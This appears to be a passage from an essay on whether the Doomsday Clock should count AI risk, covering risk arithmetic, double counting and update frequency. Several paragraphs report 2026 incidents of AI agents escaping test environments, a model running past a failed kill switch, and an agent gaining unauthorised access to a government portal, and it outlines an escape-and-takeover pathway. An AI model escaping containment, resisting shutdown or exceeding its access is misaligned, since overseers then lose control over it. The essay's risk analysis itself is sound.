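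Some of the disagreement may come from different expectations about the pace of AI progress. In the 2026 survey, the median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid as it is if progress is slow, so two experts who disagree only about the pace could give very different totals. Experts and superforecasters roughly agreed about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70 percent. Sceptics of extinction can therefore expect plenty of harm from AI but doubt that it would reach the scale the clock is meant to represent.

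### A catastrophe that has never happened

Another objection is that no AI catastrophe has occurred, so a board has no record to judge from. The usual reply is that there has never been a nuclear war between nuclear powers either, and that estimates of its probability are also subjective.

*Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (Sandberg, 2015) shows how little we can learn about the risk of nuclear war from the historical record. Anders Sandberg, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the chance of nuclear war at 1.4 percent a year from the fact that none had happened since 1945. Laplace's rule of succession gives the same answer. If someone starts with no idea how likely an event is, and it does not happen for *n* years, the chance that it happens next year is 1 / (*n* + 2). For the 70 years from 1945 to 2015, that is 1/72, or 1.4 percent.

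Sandberg's uncertainty range for the annual probability of nuclear war was 0.036 to 5.1 percent. Over a century, the lower figure implies a 4 percent chance of a war and the higher figure makes one nearly certain. He warned that even this calculation depends on possibly suspect assumptions, such as starting the count after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Counting 1945 as a year with a nuclear war would roughly double the estimate. He thought it might be better to call the risk "unacceptably high" than to give a number.

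So a board can't reject AI on the ground that its own judgement of nuclear risk is objective. Both records are poor, but the nuclear one is more informative. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 percent a year since 1945, the world would have had only about one chance in 5,000 of reaching 2026 without one, so the 81 years without a nuclear war are good evidence against a risk that high. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 10 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the world would have had a 66 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out very little, and future systems may be much more dangerous than those used so far.

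This difference is a reason to give AI risk a wide range of uncertainty, but not to leave it out of the total, which amounts to treating the danger as zero.

### One number for unlike dangers

Sandberg also objected to the clock for mixing dangers together. In Live Science's 2016 report *Is the Doomsday Clock Still Relevant?*, he said that the clock was "combining several things" and had perhaps been much easier to understand when it covered only nuclear war. He thought people did better with small problems than with the whole fate of the world. His example was the addition of buttons that prevent a nuclear weapon from going off by accident, a modest step that made war less likely. A clock setting of 85 seconds to midnight does not tell people which specific measures like this to ask for.

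In 2018 the journalist Tristin Hopper made a related objection in Canada's *National Post*. He agreed that there was plenty to worry about with climate change but denied that it was comparable in scale to total nuclear destruction. Wellerstein thinks the two also differ in kind. He calls climate change a "slow disaster" that unfolds over decades or centuries, and doubts that a clock is the right symbol for it.

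AI is difficult to place in a combined indicator because people who fear it disagree about how it would go wrong. A system that seized control of weapons or power grids could do its damage in days, much like a nuclear war. If people instead handed over more and more decisions to machines they no longer understood, the danger would grow slowly, with no obvious point at which it became a catastrophe.

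Both objections are sound, but they apply to the clock's present contents as much as to adding AI. A board that has combined nuclear war with climate change since 2007 can't consistently exclude AI for being a different kind of danger. Nuclear war is also not always ranked as the worst of these dangers. Oxford Martin School's *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* reports that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute think nuclear war and severe climate change could kill millions or even billions of people but would not cause extinction. By that standard, Hopper's argument would remove nuclear war from the clock along with climate change.

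A separate AI indicator would avoid mixing AI risk with other risks. When IMD launched one in 2024, Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* accused the Saudi-backed business school of using fear to generate excitement about AI. That objection concerns who published the clock and how, so it would not apply to a separate indicator from a disinterested body with a published method. A harder problem is that readers would have to compare the two clocks themselves. Unless both clocks defined midnight the same way and used the same scale, readers could not tell from them whether AI or nuclear war was the bigger danger.

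### How adding a danger moves the hand

Holz told Shapira that he would like to make the clock more mathematical with a "doomsday equation", though the board does not use one now. Even the simplest such equation shows the effect of widening a board's scope.

Suppose an indicator covers nuclear war, with a 1 percent chance a year, and engineered disease, with a 0.5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both for a year is 0.99 × 0.995, or 98.5 percent, so the combined risk is about 1.5 percent. If the board then adds AI, also at 0.5 percent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995, or 98.0 percent, and the combined risk rises by a third to about 2.0 percent, even though nothing in the world has changed.

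If halving the distance to midnight stood for a doubling of the risk, adding AI would move the clock from 85 seconds to 64, a larger move than any the board has made since it began counting in seconds. Newspapers would report that the world had become much more dangerous, when the board had only started counting a risk it had previously left out.

A change of scope can also hide good news. Suppose that in the year the board adds AI, a new treaty cuts the chance of nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.6 percent:

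| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1.50% | 1.99% |
| This year | 1.10% | 1.59% |

The danger has fallen in both columns. But if a board published only last year's figure without AI and this year's figure with AI, it would report a rise from 1.50 to 1.59 percent and move the hand towards midnight.

In 2007, the Bulletin added climate change to the Doomsday Clock in the same announcement in which it moved the hand closer to midnight, partly for nuclear reasons. The addition may have affected the move, but nobody outside the board can tell how far the hand would have moved if the clock had still covered only nuclear risk.

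Statistical offices face the same difficulty when they change the basket of goods in a price index. They calculate the index with both baskets for an overlapping period so that adding an item isn't mistaken for inflation.

### Counting the same danger twice

The sum is also too high if two of its parts overlap. In the invented example, the nuclear specialists who put the chance of war at 1 percent would have considered AI in command systems, and the AI specialists who put the danger from AI at 0.5 percent might have considered it too. If 0.2 points of the AI figure stand for a nuclear war that an AI system sets off, the nuclear figure already includes them. AI then adds only 0.3 points, so the combined risk is about 1.8 percent, not 2.0, and 40 percent of the apparent rise would come from double counting.

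Neither group of specialists is mistaken. Each estimated how much danger would disappear without its own technology, and those estimates can add up to more than the total. The same is true of lung cancer among asbestos workers who smoke. Many of the cases needed both causes, so removing either one would have prevented them. Those cases count toward both the share due to smoking and the share due to asbestos, so the two shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

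Experts disagree about how much AI risk overlaps with other catastrophic risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. Some who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought that nuclear war and pandemics remain large dangers on their own. A board that added the first group's AI figure to an ordinary estimate of nuclear risk would count much of the danger twice.

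The opposite error is to leave out how one danger can set off another. Holz said that when he works on his equation, the links between dangers are "critical", because even mild ones can change the result radically. For example, specialists might put the chance of nuclear war at 1 percent in an ordinary year. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a serious AI crisis, such as an untraceable cyberattack, and that such a crisis raises the chance of war to 11 percent. The overall risk for the year is then 0.95 × 1 percent plus 0.05 × 11 percent, or 1.5 percent, which is half as high again as the specialists' estimate.

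The best argument for treating AI as a threat multiplier is that it affects nuclear risk in ways a board can look for in particular places, such as missile warning. That effect belongs in the assessment of nuclear risk whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence.

### A yearly setting and a fast-moving danger

The evidence on AI has changed a great deal since the board set the clock in January 2026. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. By May, the newest systems could complete tasks so long that METR considered its measurements at that length unreliable. In August, it published a report on how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the July attack on Hugging Face. To judge the danger of losing control of AI, a board needs evidence both of what AI can do, such as the task measurements, and of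 whether it stays within its limits, such as the August report.

According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed in September that AI agents had escaped from test environments. The heads of four leading laboratories also endorsed slowing down development that month, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns. The clock has stayed at 85 seconds throughout. The board can move the hand at any time, so it may have seen no reason to, or it may only have been waiting for January.

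Eugene Rabinowitch wanted the clock to show the continuous level of danger, not the news. That principle suits arsenals, which take years to build, better than it suits AI, where the abilities of the leading systems, and therefore the level of danger, may change considerably within a year.

More frequent settings would create a different problem, because AI incidents can become public long after they happen. Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. A board that reset its clock every month would have missed the incident in June and might have reported a growing danger in September because of an incident three months old. Monthly settings would also make the clock follow publicity, as the Geopolitical Risk Index follows newspaper coverage.

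The board might do better to keep the yearly setting and publish a dated note on AI at its other meeting of the year. The note could record what had changed and whether those changes would have affected the setting. It could also draw on short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes asking its panel to predict near-term progress on METR's measure, and the board could compare those predictions with the results before its next decision.

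### Conditions both sides could accept

People who think AI is the greatest danger of the century won't agree with people who think the fear is overblown about how far AI should move the Doomsday Clock's hand. But the two groups could still agree on what a board must do before it counts AI as a danger in its own right.

It should state a pathway from an AI system to the end of civilisation. The Bulletin came close to asking for this in 2024. CSER's *Response to the 2024 Doomsday Clock announcement* (2024), from a Cambridge research centre, quotes its view that an AI threat must involve "a link to devices that can change the state of the physical world". Holz asked for more when he invited Shapira to describe one full scenario "beginning to end". A pathway for loss of control might have four steps:

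1. An AI system escapes from the place where its developers meant to keep it.
2. People cannot switch it off.
3. It gains the means to do harm on the scale of a nuclear war.
4. Governments fail to stop it.

Evidence from 2026 bears on the first two steps. Several companies have admitted escapes. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. None of these incidents shows a system with the means to destroy civilisation, which is the third step and the one sceptics and worriers mainly disagree about. If two experts agreed on every other step but put the chance of the third at 1 percent and 50 percent, their final estimates would differ by a factor of fifty, and readers would know that the difference came from the third step.

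The board should also publish a separate reading for each danger, so that the total doesn't hide a change in its judgement of AI. It already has most of the material. Holz told Shapira that the members divide into groups by subject, write papers on what worries them and present these to the whole board. He said the most frightening presentation in the last few years has always come from the biologists, which the clock doesn't show. To avoid double counting, the board could include AI's effect on nuclear command in the nuclear reading, note how large that effect is, and limit the AI reading to catastrophes that AI could cause without acting through another danger on the list.

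In the first year, the Bulletin should announce the change of scope and give two times, one that counts AI as a danger in its own right and one that doesn't. Since Holz says that worries about loss of control already influence the board's view of AI, the members would first have to work out how much those worries contributed to the present setting of 85 seconds to midnight. That would be awkward, but it would give readers information that no statement so far has included.

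Finally, the board should publish how far its members disagree about each danger. Holz, its chair, told Shapira he would be shocked if the overall chance of civilisation ending over roughly the next century were below 20 percent, and he thought 30 to 50 percent most likely. Publishing eighteen such ranges for AI, without names, would show whether the board broadly shares his concern. A reader who trusted the sceptics on the board could then discount the AI reading and still use the rest of the clock.
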